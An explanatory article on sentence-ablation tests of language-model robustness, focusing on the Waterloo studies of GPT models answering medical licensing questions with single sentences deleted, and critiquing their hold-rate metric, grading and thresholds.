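# Sentence-Ablation Tests of Language Model Robustness

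## How the test works

A sentence-ablation test measures how much a language model's answer depends on each sentence of a question. A language model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and writes replies to typed input. In machine learning, "ablation" means removing part of a system, or part of its input, to see what changes. The tester asks the model the full question, then asks it again several times, leaving out a different sentence each time, and checks whether the answer changes.

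The best-documented use of the test on chatbots comes from the University of Waterloo in Canada. Barnard, Van Sittert and Rambhatla (2023), in *Self-Diagnosis and Large Language Models*, applied it to questions from the United States medical licensing examination and called it iterative sentence dropout. Zada, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis*, published a revised version with a newer model and more graders, and named the whole procedure EvalPrompt. Both studies used the test because people leave things out when they describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and deleting a sentence from an exam question is an easy way to imitate that.

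### The procedure

Exam questions suit the test because they come with an answer key and have a regular structure, with several sentences of case history followed by a question sentence. The question sentence is always kept, since the model would have nothing to answer without it. Each variant is the full text with one of the other sentences removed, so an exam question with n removable sentences has n variants.

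Barnard and colleagues first made the questions open-ended, reasoning that a person at home does not type in a list of candidate diagnoses. They deleted the lettered options, changed "Which of the following" to "What", and added an instruction at the start to answer in one sentence. They then asked the model every full question and kept only those whose answers both graders marked correct. Without this filter, answers that were wrong from the start would count as instability rather than ignorance.

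Each variant goes to the model in a fresh session. A chatbot takes the earlier part of a conversation as input to its next reply, so a model that had just received the full question would still have the missing sentence available. The Waterloo authors also set the temperature, a parameter that controls randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero, so that the replies would vary as little as possible. The steps fit in a few lines:

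```
input: removable sentences s1 ... sn, question sentence Q, answer key

reply = ask(s1 ... sn, Q)              # new session
if grade(reply, key) is not "correct": stop

held = 0
for i = 1 to n:
    variant = (s1 ... sn without si), Q
    reply = ask(variant)               # new session
    if grade(reply, key) is "correct": held = held + 1

hold rate = held / n
```

Splitting the text takes more care than is apparent from the pseudocode. Barnard and colleagues identified the question sentence by its "What...?" form, which works only after the rewriting step has put every question in that form. Zada and colleagues keep the question sentence, so their formula gives one fewer variant than there are sentences, but their own illustration shows three variants for a three-sentence question. The formula is the version to follow. Because sentences are divided by punctuation, one sentence may contain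 several facts, and deleting it removes them all.

The test needs only n + 1 model queries per question, but grading the replies takes more effort when people do it. In the 2025 study, 29 questions reached the deletion stage and yielded 152 variants, a little over five per question. Six assessors each graded the replies to these variants and to the 94 full questions, for a total of 246 replies and 1,476 judgements.

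The assessors chose among four labels: correct, partially correct, incorrect and ambiguous. Under the 2023 guidelines a reply broader than the key, such as "mammal" where the key is "dog", is partially correct, and a reply that names one of the other original options is automatically incorrect. A variant holds only if every assessor calls the reply correct. The hold rate is then the share of variants on which the answer stays correct:

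hold rate = variants still answered correctly ÷ all variants

There are two ways to calculate this share over a set of questions, and they can give different results. Suppose all twelve variants of one question hold, but neither of another question's two variants does. Pooling the variants gives 12 out of 14, or 86 per cent, while averaging the two questions' rates gives 50 per cent. The Waterloo paper pools the variants, so longer questions count for more because they have more variants.

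A flip is a change of answer between the full question and a variant, or between two runs of the same text. If the model answered the full question correctly, a variant that fails to hold is usually also a flip, unless the grader marked two replies with the same content differently. In other cases, the two measures can differ. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) uses "flip rate" for the share of medical questions on which a model changes its answer after the options are reordered. A change from one wrong option to another counts as a flip under this definition, even though it doesn't affect accuracy.

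### A worked example: the mortuary student's rash

Barnard and colleagues illustrate the method with a sample question about a 28-year-old man who has had a rash on his wrists and hands for two months. He has several hobbies and jobs, each of which might explain the rash. The original options were a change of laundry detergent, chemicals from motorcycle repair, handling pigeons, pesticides, and latex gloves. The correct answer is latex gloves. Of the item's eight sentences, the one that asks the question always stays, and removing each of the other seven in turn produces seven variants.

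The paper uses this question only to show how to build the prompts and does not report how the model answered its variants. The expectations below are therefore inferred from the question's wording, not taken from model results or a clinician's ruling.

| Removed sentence, in summary | Should the answer stand? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A man of 28 has had a rash on his wrists and hands for two months | Yes | The examination sentence locates the rash again, and his age hardly matters |
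| He is a first-year mortuary science student | Much weaker | No other sentence mentions work that normally requires latex gloves |
| He works on a farm at weekends | Yes | Its main use is to make pesticides plausible |
| He raises pigeons and repairs motorcycles | Yes | It makes two other wrong options plausible |
| He recently changed his detergent | Yes | It makes one more wrong option plausible |
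| Examination finds a red rash over both hands, up to the wrist creases | Weaker | The glove-shaped outline is gone, and solvents or pesticides could also irritate the hands |
| The rash is nowhere else on the body | Yes, for the most part | It counts against detergent, but the examination has already described a rash confined to the hands |

A sentence is decisive if a competent expert would no longer give the same answer without it. Whether a sentence is decisive depends partly on the format of the question. The mortuary sentence looks decisive in the open-ended version, because an expert who knew only about a farm, some pigeons, a few motorcycles and a new detergent would have little reason to say "latex gloves". If the question lists the five options, the same expert might still choose gloves, because the rash stops where a glove stops.

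The examination sentence is harder to classify. Without it, the question still describes a mortuary student with a rash on his hands, which suggests gloves as the cause but would also fit embalming chemicals. A yes-or-no label is too coarse here. Annotators in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical models under uncertainty, rated removed information as essential, helpful but not strictly necessary, or irrelevant. The examination sentence probably belongs in the middle category.

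Three of the seven sentences do little except point towards a wrong option, and deleting one of them might well help a model answer correctly. The test cannot detect this improvement because it creates variants only after a model has answered the full question correctly. A model that chose the detergent as the cause would fail this filter, so no variants would be made for it.

### Two meanings of robustness

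"Robustness" refers to two opposite behaviours in a model that has lost a sentence from its input. If the answer doesn't depend on the missing sentence, the model should keep it, as a careful physician keeps a diagnosis when the patient forgets to mention an unimportant detail. If the answer does depend on the sentence, the model should reconsider or ask a question.

*One Word, Different Action* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow verbal instructions, gives the two requirements separate names. Let a\*(x, s) be the correct decision for an instruction x in a physical situation s. If a rewording x⁺ doesn't change the task, then a\*(x, s) = a\*(x⁺, s), and a robot that makes the correct decision under both wordings has "decision invariance". If a change x⁻ alters what the task requires, then a\*(x, s) ≠ a\*(x⁻, s), and a robot that updates its decision accordingly has "decision sensitivity".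 In the exam question, deleting the pigeons is a change of the x⁺ type and deleting the mortuary is close to the x⁻ type. The fit is imperfect because the best response to a missing fact may be abstention, which means declining to answer or asking for the missing information.

Crossing the kind of sentence with the model's behaviour gives four cases:

| | Answer held | Answer changed, or the model abstained |
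|---|---|---|
| **Sentence not decisive** | Good: the model ignored a loss that does not matter | Bad: the answer hung on an irrelevant detail |
| **Sentence decisive** | Bad: the model gave the old answer without the grounds for it | Good: the model responded to the loss |

The hold rate adds up the left-hand column, where one cell is good and the other bad. If p is the share of removable sentences that are decisive, then

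hold rate = (1 − p) × (hold rate on other sentences) + p × (hold rate on decisive sentences)

A good model should have a hold rate near 0 on decisive sentences and near 1 on the others. The single figure rises as either rate gets closer to its target.

The rash question shows what this does to a comparison of models. Count the mortuary and examination sentences as decisive for the sake of the arithmetic. An imaginary model that answers "latex gloves" to any question about a rash on the hands holds on seven variants out of seven. A model that reasons as the table above recommends holds on the five harmless deletions and changes its answer or abstains on the other two, which gives it 5/7, or 71 per cent. Now take a model that loses the answer when the farm or the detergent disappears but still says "latex gloves" with no mortuary in the text. It also scores 5/7. The hold rate puts the model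 that ignores the case history at the top and cannot tell the sensible model from the erratic one. (If only the mortuary sentence is decisive, the sensible model scores 6/7 and still comes second.)

Zada and colleagues treated a hold rate above 60 per cent as evidence that the answers are robust, but they did not label whether each deleted sentence mattered. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) raises a similar objection in another field, noting that a model that produced generic, template-like content would look perfectly invariant while showing no sensitivity.

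There is experimental evidence, from programming rather than medicine, that models can tolerate missing words yet fail to respond to a word that changes the task. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 programming problems and ran the resulting code against the tests for the original problem. When they progressively deleted words but kept the function's descriptive name, the code still passed about 85 per cent of the time, even after they reported removing 90 per cent of the prompt. (According to their methods section, each step deleted a tenth of the *remaining* text. Ten such steps would leave about 35 per cent of it, so the loss may have been smaller than they state.) When they instead swapped a word that changes the task, such as "max" for "min", only 54 per cent of the programs departed from the original solution. With a neutral function name,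 the median pass rate under deletion fell to 65 per cent, which indicates that much of the apparent stability came from the descriptive name, which let the models reproduce a familiar solution without the specification.

A tester also cannot tell good flips from bad ones by how strongly a sentence moves the model. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test inside the model. They kept the question sentence, blocked the model's access to each sentence of the case history in turn, and measured how much the preferred option's lead over the runner-up shrank. The sentence with the largest effect may be a key clinical finding, or it may be a distractor, an added remark that is irrelevant to the case but evokes a wrong option. In their example, an aunt's comment about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers changes the answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. To separate findings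 from distractors, they also had to measure how poorly the sentence matched the rest of the case in the model's internal representations. In questions where a distractor had turned a right answer wrong, the distractor was the worst-matching sentence 78 to 93 per cent of the time. In ordinary questions, the most influential sentence was the worst match only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, slightly below chance.

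In practice, someone outside the model can address this by labelling the sentences and reporting two hold rates instead of one. Even then, the bottom right-hand cell of the table includes behaviours of very different value. Without the mortuary sentence, a model that confidently blames pesticides and one that asks what the man does for a living have both changed their answers. The Waterloo labels cannot separate these replies, because the 2023 guidelines have no category for abstention and count any answer that is neither correct nor partially correct as "incorrect". The instruction to answer in one sentence also leaves a model little room to ask a question.

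### Where the method comes from

Researchers were deleting pieces of input well before chatbots existed, but their purpose was to explain why a neural network had made a decision. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the logarithm of the probability that the network gave the correct label. By this measure, words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" were important. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the network did better without them. One was "bonehead", an insult used as praise in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the network's decision about a hotel review. Checking every combination is infeasible for all but short texts, so they trained a second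 model to search for an approximate answer.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned erasure into a standard measurement. Their benchmark collects seven datasets in which people have marked the rationale for each answer, meaning the snippets of text that support it. It also scores the rationales that models supply. Write m(x) for the probability that a model gives to its original prediction when it reads the whole input x, and r for the rationale. The two scores are

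comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model's confidence in its answer is 90 per cent with the full text, 30 per cent without the rationale, and 85 per cent with only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60, a large drop, which indicates that the rationale influenced the prediction. Sufficiency is 0.05. A low sufficiency value is better because it means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the original confidence. DeYoung and colleagues offered both metrics as a starting point, without claiming they were the best possible.

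Deleting a single unit gives a comprehensiveness score for that unit. In a small demonstration in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026), removing the hallmark clause from a description of psoriasis lowered the probability of that diagnosis from above 99.99 per cent to 0.12 per cent. In descriptions of asthma and malaria, removing any single clause changed the probability by no more than 0.02 points, because the other clauses still supported the diagnosis. The author wrote all four narratives and labelled the clauses without clinical validation, so the results are only illustrative. The results also show what the model relied on, which may not be what an expert would consider decisive.

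A tester who sees only a chatbot's written reply can't calculate a change in probability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a version of comprehensiveness that doesn't require probabilities. It scores 1 if the prediction changes after the deletion and 0 if it stays the same. When only one sentence is deleted, the score shows whether removing that sentence flipped the prediction.

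The sentence-ablation test takes its measurement from *ERASER* but interprets the result in the opposite way. In *ERASER*, a large drop counts in the rationale's favor because it shows that the model used the evidence it cited, whereas in the Waterloo studies the model loses a point for the same drop. Both interpretations are valid because *ERASER* removes text already identified as evidence, while the ablation test removes each sentence in turn, whether or not it is evidence.

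The test does not measure sufficiency, which would mean asking the model for a diagnosis from the mortuary and examination sentences alone. That query would be easy to add. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) explains why the two scores belong together. Cited evidence can be enough to support a prediction without being necessary for it, in which case the model could have reached the same label from other cues in the input. The older approach is also still used in medicine. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) has commercial models quote, word for word, the part of an exam question behind each step of their reasoning, then deletes a quoted passage and asks again.

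A long-standing worry about erasure is that deleting text can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model may fail because the input is odd and not because information is missing. To address this, *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) also uses "soft" scores, which mask only a fraction of each word's internal representation, but this requires access to the model's internals. Removing whole sentences at least leaves grammatical text, though the result can still be strange. The first variant of the rash question opens with "He is a first-year mortuary science student", and the reader doesn't learn who "he" is until "this patient" in the last line. Most readers would cope with that, and a model probably would too, but a flip on that variant would not by itself show whether the missing facts or the odd opening had caused it.

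## Human-graded tests on medical licensing questions

In both Waterloo studies, a little over six in ten answers stayed correct when the question was missing one sentence. Barnard and colleagues took this in 2023 as a sign that even small omissions damage a chatbot's medical answers. Zada and colleagues got nearly the same figure in 2025 but called the answers robust because they used a different standard of comparison. The figures also depend on who graded the replies and how many graders had to agree.

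Both studies used 94 questions from the published sample test for Step 1, the first of the licensing exam's three parts. Zada and colleagues did not use the later parts because they considered them too medically complex for the general population.

### The 2023 round

Barnard and colleagues sent their questions to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model closely related to the original ChatGPT, in February and March 2023. Two assessors without medical expertise graded the replies. They could look up unfamiliar terms, and their guidelines suggested searching the web to compare the official answer with the model's.

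Each assessor marked 17 of the 94 replies correct, but only nine replies were marked correct by both. Eight were marked correct by one assessor and incorrect by the other. The paper reports 83 per cent agreement. Its written formula requires the two labels to match, but its calculation counts any two labels other than "correct" as a match. If only identical labels count, the assessors agreed on 55 of the 94 replies, or 59 per cent.

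The nine questions that passed this filter produced 56 variants, which the assessors graded as follows:

| First assessor | Second assessor | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 36 |
| Partially correct | Correct | 6 |
| Partially correct | Partially correct | 5 |
| Incorrect | Partially correct | 2 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 7 |

The hold rate is 36 out of 56, or 64 per cent. Both assessors called the reply incorrect for only seven of the 20 variants that failed to hold. For the other 13, at least one assessor thought the reply was correct or partly correct. All 20 count equally as failures in the hold rate, although a patient is better off with a vaguer version of the right diagnosis than with the wrong one.

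Barnard and colleagues concluded that even minimal changes to medical questions affect ChatGPT's ability to answer them. They found this especially worrying because the questions are written for medical students, and a member of the public would probably describe the same problem less well. They also observed that the model never expressed doubt, except by opening some answers with "likely" or "most likely". A user who got a wrong answer because they had left something out would have had no warning in the reply.

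### Question 108

The paper includes replies to variants only for question 108. In this question, a 67-year-old man is worried about his memory. He sometimes forgets the names of acquaintances, occasionally has trouble finding a word, and needs a list when he goes shopping. He lives alone, manages his own finances and works part-time as an accountant. Most of the remaining sentences report normal findings, including his vital signs, neurological examination, speech, mood and concentration. He recalls three of four objects after five minutes. The question asks what the physician should say to him, and the official answer is that his memory loss is probably consistent with normal ageing.

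One of the two printed variants leaves out the statement that the patient is fully oriented, meaning he knows who he is, where he is and the date. The model still recommended telling him that his memory loss was probably due to age, and added advice about exercise and diet. The other variant leaves out the sentence about his normal mood, and the model gave almost the same reply, adding mental stimulation to the advice. Both assessors marked both replies correct.

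Removing the sentence about orientation would deprive an expert of almost no information, since a man who calculates quickly and follows written commands is unlikely to be confused about where he is. The sentence about mood matters more, because depression can cause complaints of poor memory and no other sentence in the question describes his mood. Without it, a doctor might still reassure the patient, but would probably want to ask about his mood. The assessors' labels didn't distinguish between these two cases, so both variants count equally as successes.

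Question 108 also has an outsized effect on the study's result, because its 15 removable sentences account for 15 of the 56 variants, or 27 per cent. If all 15 held, which is plausible for a question made up largely of normal findings, then only 21 of the 41 variants of the other eight questions held, or 51 per cent. If only the two printed variants of question 108 held, then 34 of the other 41 did, or 83 per cent. Barnard and colleagues don't give results for each question, so the hold rate for the other eight could be anywhere in that range.

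The exam also contains questions that should become unanswerable when a sentence is deleted. Zada and colleagues illustrate their rewriting step with a two-sentence question about white blood cells. The first sentence gives the mean count in a group of 100 people as 7,500 per cubic millimetre, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The second asks what counts about half of these people will have if the counts are normally distributed. The only possible variant deletes the first sentence, which contains the mean. A competent reader could still say "below the mean" but could not supply a number. If a model still answered "below 7,500", the variant would hold, but the model would be drawing on something other than the question, perhaps a memory of this widely available sample test. Zada and colleagues do not report whether this question reached the deletion stage.

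The same question shows a problem with removing the answer options. Half of a normally distributed group lies below the mean, half lies above it, and about half lies between 6,800 and 8,200, so all three are correct answers to the open-ended version. The official key has only the first because the original options did not include the others.

### A model as grader

Barnard and colleagues also had a model grade the replies, to see whether people could use ChatGPT to check facts. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 because it was the most capable model available to them. It was newer than the model that wrote the replies, although they describe the test as ChatGPT assessing its own answers.

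| Label | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 | Grading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **94 full questions** | | | |
| Correct | 17 | 17 | 23 |
| Partially correct | 23 | 25 | 54 |
| Incorrect | 49 | 50 | 16 |
| Ambiguous | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **56 variants** | | | |
| Correct | 36 | 42 | 28 |
| Partially correct | 11 | 7 | 21 |
| Incorrect | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT graded more generously than the human assessors on the full questions and more strictly on the variants. The paper concludes that ChatGPT is optimistic when the risk is high and cautious when optimism would be welcome, the opposite of what a healthcare application needs.

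A simpler explanation for much of this pattern is that the grading model used "partially correct" far more often than the humans did. This made it look optimistic on the full questions, where most replies were wrong, and cautious on the variants, where most were right. The explanation doesn't require assuming that the grader responded to risk, but it is incomplete, because the model also marked more of the full-question replies correct than either assessor did.

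The two printed replies to question 108 are examples of this strictness. The grading model labeled both "partially correct", apparently because of their advice about exercise and diet. Barnard and colleagues write that their guidelines support this label but that human intuition should overrule them. But the guidelines reserve "partially correct" for replies that are too broad or too narrow, or that add a rival answer. They label an example of a correct answer with extra information "correct", so a grader could accept the advice about diet without overruling them.

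Using the model's grades for the variants would have lowered the hold rate from 64 per cent to 50 per cent for the same replies.

### The 2025 round

Zada and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and six volunteer assessors, three of whom were medical experts. GPT-4 was considerably better at the full questions. Individual assessors marked between 39 and 51 of its 94 answers correct, and all six marked the same 29 (31 per cent) correct.

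The assessors often disagreed about the replies that were not unanimously judged correct. All six chose the same label for 32 replies, but 29 of those were labelled "correct", so they agreed on a lower label for only three. On question 54.1, the lay assessors chose partially correct, ambiguous and correct, while one expert chose incorrect and two chose partially correct. Zada and colleagues interpreted this disagreement as a failing of the model, arguing that a clear answer would lead everyone to the same judgement. The disagreement could equally reflect differences in how strictly people apply the labels.

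GPT-4's replies to 92 of the 152 variants satisfied all six assessors. That is the 61 per cent in the paper's abstract. The authors' other counts support quite different hold rates for the same 152 replies:

| Who has to call the reply correct | Variants | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|
| The most lenient single assessor | 133 | 88% |
| An average single assessor | about 122 | 80% |
| All three lay assessors | 111 or 114 | 73% or 75% |
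| The strictest single assessor | 105 | 69% |
| All three experts | 96 | 63% |
| All six assessors | 92 | 61% |

The three lay assessors agreed that at least 111 replies were correct, so each accepted at least that many, and the strictest assessor must have been an expert. Most of the gap between 80 and 61 per cent therefore comes from requiring the experts to agree. Requiring the lay assessors to agree as well removes only four more variants.

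The two figures for the lay assessors come from an inconsistency in the paper. One table lists 111 variants that all three lay assessors called correct. Another divides them into 92 that the experts also unanimously accepted and 22 that they did not, which makes 114. The number of variants to which the lay assessors all gave the same label also differs by three, with 119 in one table and 122 in the other. The expert totals match in both tables. The simplest explanation is a miscount among the 22, which would not change the headline figure, but the published tables are not enough to confirm this. Zada and colleagues have released the questions and GPT-4's answers, but the individual ratings are available only on request.

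Requiring unanimity also makes the two rounds hard to compare. Each extra grader can lower the unanimous hold rate but never raise it, so 61 per cent from six people is a better result than 61 per cent from two. The closest match for the 2023 figure is the unanimous verdict of the lay assessors in 2025. Between the two, the hold rate rose from 64 per cent with text-davinci-003 to 73 or 75 per cent with GPT-4, even though a third person had to agree. The comparison is still loose because each model was tested only on variants of questions it had already answered correctly, nine for text-davinci-003 and 29 for GPT-4.

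### The 60 per cent threshold

Zada and colleagues set the same standard for three properties of GPT-4's answers. The answers would count as clear if all six assessors gave identical labels at least 60 per cent of the time, as correct if all six accepted at least 60 per cent of them, and as robust if at least 60 per cent of the variants held. GPT-4 scored 34, 31 and 61 per cent. The authors concluded that it was unclear, incorrect and robust, and that it was unsuitable for self-diagnosis because it had passed only one test of the three. (As worded, their hypothesis that GPT-4 is unsuitable would have been confirmed if it had passed all three. They evidently meant the reverse.)

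GPT-4 passed the robustness test with 92 of 152 variants, the smallest number that meets the 60 per cent threshold. If one assessor had downgraded one accepted reply, the hold rate would have been 59.9 per cent and GPT-4 would have failed. The discrepancy in the lay ratings, at three variants, is larger than that margin, and the result makes no allowance for chance. The failure on correctness doesn't depend on the counting rule, since even the most generous assessor accepted only 51 of the 94 full answers, or 54 per cent.

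The threshold comes from the exam's pass mark of about 60 per cent. Zada and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kung, Cheatham, Medenilla and others that tested ChatGPT on licensing questions against that mark. Barnard and colleagues had criticised the same study for grading too leniently, because it left out ambiguous replies and let its graders reach a consensus instead of judging independently. The 2025 version uses the same pass mark as that study but requires six independent people to agree.

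A pass mark is the share of questions a candidate must get right to qualify. It was not meant to set how many right answers a candidate may lose when a sentence is missing. A model at the threshold gives a worse answer on four out of ten deletions, and nothing about the exam implies that this is acceptable. A score below the threshold isn't necessarily bad either. A model that abandoned its answer only when a decisive sentence was deleted would fail if more than 40 per cent of the removable sentences were decisive.

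The experts in the study graded replies but did not answer the questions themselves. A comparison with doctors would have been more informative. If physicians had kept the official answer on 90 per cent of the same 152 variants, GPT-4 would look fragile at 61 per cent. If they had kept it on 60 per cent and asked for more information on the others, GPT-4's score would be unremarkable, although it would still matter whether GPT-4 and the physicians had kept the official answer on the same variants.

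GPT-4 answered 61 per cent of the variants correctly. The variants came only from questions whose full versions it had answered correctly, so the right baseline is 100 per cent, and the deletions lowered its score by 39 percentage points. Zada and colleagues compare the variant score only with GPT-4's 31 per cent on the original questions and note that it is far higher, but the 31 per cent includes questions that GPT-4 got wrong and that were not used to make variants.

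The same threshold would also have reversed the verdict of 2023. With a hold rate of 64 per cent, text-davinci-003 would have passed.

### A third interpretation

The Waterloo group reached a different conclusion in a manuscript submitted to the journal between the two versions, in September 2024. In *Large Language Models for Self-Diagnosis*, Zada, Tam and colleagues (2024) named robustness in the abstract as one of the properties they wanted to understand, but did not call GPT-4 robust. They reported that, when they removed sentences, non-experts tended to rate 27 per cent additional responses as correct, and they took this to indicate an increased risk of spreading medical misinformation. A later abstract of the same manuscript omits this finding and describes GPT-4 as robust because 61 per cent exceeds 60 per cent.

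It isn't clear what the 27 per cent is a percentage of. The abstract also puts GPT-4's accuracy at 36 per cent, which probably comes from averaging the two groups' unanimous counts, 33 for the lay assessors and 35 for the experts. The published tables contain no equally obvious source for the 27 per cent, but they do show a related pattern, in which the lay group was more lenient than the experts only after the deletions. On the full questions, the lay assessors unanimously accepted four replies that the experts did not, and the experts unanimously accepted six that the lay assessors did not. On the variants, those numbers were 22 (or 19, if the lower total is right) and four.

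Zada and colleagues included non-experts to simulate self-diagnosis, but gave every assessor the official answer, which someone at home wouldn't have. The lay ratings therefore show how people without medical training compare a reply with an answer they know is right, not whether they would believe the reply. They don't support the troubling conclusion that patients are more easily misled when they leave something out.

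The answer key causes another problem for the robustness verdict. The paper defines a grade as a function of the model's reply and the official answer, without the shortened question as an input. An assessor who followed this definition would accept "latex gloves" as the cause of the rash whether or not the variant still mentioned mortuary work, because the reply matches the key. The experts knew enough to notice when the shortened question no longer supported the answer, but their task did not require them to check.

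The 2023 and 2025 conclusions are therefore less contradictory than they appear, because one emphasises the 36 per cent of answers that got worse and the other the 61 per cent that did not. Without labels for the deleted sentences, neither study can show which emphasis is right.

### Limitations the authors acknowledge

Both versions include the caveat that exam questions are more detailed than anything a typical user would write. Barnard and colleagues had hoped the deletions would correct for this, but conceded that a question missing one sentence probably still contains more information than a real person would provide. They recommended collecting real searches by people trying to diagnose themselves. Zada and colleagues added that users may lack technical vocabulary and called for a dataset of shorter, more realistic questions. Their limitations section no longer mentions that deleting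 a single sentence may be too mild a test, although this is directly relevant to their claim of robustness.

The authors also warn that models tend to do best on subjects that are well represented in their training data. They raise this as a fairness concern, since questions about rare conditions or underrepresented groups might get worse answers, but they did not test for it. The limitation is more serious for the hold rate than for accuracy, because the filter keeps questions that a model cannot answer from reaching the deletion stage. The hold rate therefore contains no information about the model's weakest subjects.

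### GPT-3.5 and later models

Zada and colleagues also ran their procedure on GPT-3.5, and they write that the difference between the two models proves that language models continue to improve. The GPT-3.5 results appear only in a supplementary file, and the main text does not specify whether accuracy, the hold rate or both improved. This matters because a model can answer many more questions correctly without becoming less sensitive to a missing sentence.

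No preprint appears to have repeated the human-graded test on models from 2025 or 2026, though a medical journal may have published a replication. The figures of 64 and 61 per cent describe two models that OpenAI has long since replaced, so they are not a reliable guide to how current chatbots would perform.

Later researchers have used related methods without human graders. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* includes a demonstration in which removing the most characteristic clause from a description of arthritis reduced the probability of that diagnosis from 98.7 to 8.2 per cent and changed the prediction. Deletion can therefore have a large effect on a recent model, but the demonstration used four invented cases, so it cannot provide a hold rate.

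Other studies add a sentence instead of removing one. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (2025) reports that a single irrelevant sentence containing a medical term reduced accuracy on neurosurgery board questions by up to 20.4 per cent. Open-source general-purpose models were affected most, and commercial models less. Hong and colleagues added sentences they had selected to be as misleading as possible, and accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 19 to 32 percentage points across nine open models, including models trained for medicine and for step-by-step reasoning. The same models lost 7 to 13 points with distractors from an older benchmark, which had not been selected this way.

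These figures can't be converted into hold rates, because a model that ignores irrelevant additions may still miss the absence of something important. But adding a sentence has an advantage over the Waterloo design, because if the new sentence is truly irrelevant, the correct answer stays the same and any change from right to wrong is an error. Hong and colleagues checked this by asking two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology to review 100 of the altered questions, and neither thought the added sentence changed any of the correct answers.

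## Tests that ask experts which sentences matter

The Waterloo hold rates are hard to interpret because nobody judged which deletions should have changed the answer. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) allows a rough estimate of how many should have. Clinicians helped label every sentence in its 134 excerpts from hospital notes by importance for answering a patient's question. About 26 per cent of the sentences were "essential", meaning that the answer must use them, and another 20 per cent were "supplementary", meaning helpful but not necessary.

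Suppose that 26 per cent of the removable sentences in the Waterloo questions were decisive as well. (Nobody has measured the true share, and exam questions may differ from hospital notes.) An ideal model would then have a hold rate of 74 per cent. GPT-4's 61 per cent could come from a model that always changes its answer when it loses a decisive sentence and keeps 82 per cent of the answers it should keep. It could also come from a model that keeps only 47 per cent of those answers and never changes its answer when it loses a decisive sentence, so that every change it makes is a mistake. Labels showing which of the 152 variants lack a decisive sentence would distinguish between these two cases.

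### Physician trainees' labels

For *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) collected labels of this kind for 2,000 medical exam questions sampled from four collections. They recruited 36 physician trainees, most of them senior medical students. After answering a question, a trainee labelled every sentence of the case as highly relevant, of low relevance, or irrelevant. The instructions come close to defining a decisive sentence, since they call a sentence highly relevant if removing it would significantly affect the answer, and irrelevant if removing it wouldn't affect anyone's answer. Low relevance covers background information and findings that help to rule out other diagnoses.

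Labels counted only if the trainee had chosen the right answer, which happened in 2,918 of 6,224 responses. After this filter, 1,300 questions had at least one sentence to remove, and each had labels from one to three trainees. Hao and colleagues average the trainees' ratings, although they describe the combined label as a majority vote. If one trainee rates a sentence as highly relevant and two rate it as having low relevance, the combined label is highly relevant.

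The team gave GPT-4o the trainees' instructions and had it label the same sentences. For three open models, the team instead used ContextCite, a tool that estimates how much each input sentence contributed to a model's answer, and selected as many top-scoring sentences as the trainees had marked highly relevant. Agreement with the trainees was 66 per cent for Llama-70B, 56 per cent for Qwen-14B, 45 per cent for Qwen-72B and 48 per cent for GPT-4o's labels.

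These percentages need to be compared with chance. If half the sentences in a question are highly relevant, a random selection will be right about half the time, so Qwen-72B's 45 per cent may be no better than guessing. More accurate models did not always agree more with the trainees. GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly on three of the four collections, but its labels matched the trainees' less often than those of the much weaker Qwen-14B. The method may explain part of that gap, because asking a model which sentences matter is different from estimating which ones influenced its answer.

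Hao and colleagues then deleted all the low-relevance and irrelevant sentences at once and asked the questions again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the deletion. The trainees' figures after the deletion come from a subset of 248 questions.

| Source of the questions | Trainees | GPT-4o | Llama-70B | Qwen-72B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general medical exam questions) | 84.2 → 89.3 | 95.6 → 96.4 | 77.9 → 92.2 | 89.3 → 92.2 | 69.8 → 66.3 |
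| Medbullets (licensing exam practice) | 65.8 → 76.4 | 74.5 → 84.1 | 48.7 → 69.6 | 62.4 → 67.6 | 40.9 → 44.2 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge (difficult real cases) | 55.2 → 64.5 | 68.5 → 78.7 | 48.1 → 66.8 | 57.9 → 67.9 | 51.4 → 52.8 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions, ten options) | 23.5 → 59.5 | 16.4 → 41.2 | 14.9 → 21.4 | 16.2 → 27.0 | 18.9 → 21.1 |

Fifteen of the sixteen model scores rose, and Hao and colleagues conclude that removing distracting text helps. However, the "before" and "after" scores probably don't cover the same questions. Weighting GPT-4o's four "before" scores by the number of questions retained from each source gives 60.7 per cent. Weighting them by the full size of the four collections, about 4,050 questions, gives 39.3 per cent, which is the paper's overall figure. The four models' "before" scores on Medbullets also correspond to whole numbers of questions out of the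 full 298, but not out of the 207 retained.

The "before" scores therefore almost certainly include every question in the collections, while the "after" scores include only questions that at least one trainee answered correctly. Those questions are likely to be easier for models too. Some of the improvement must come from this selection, and the published figures don't show how much.

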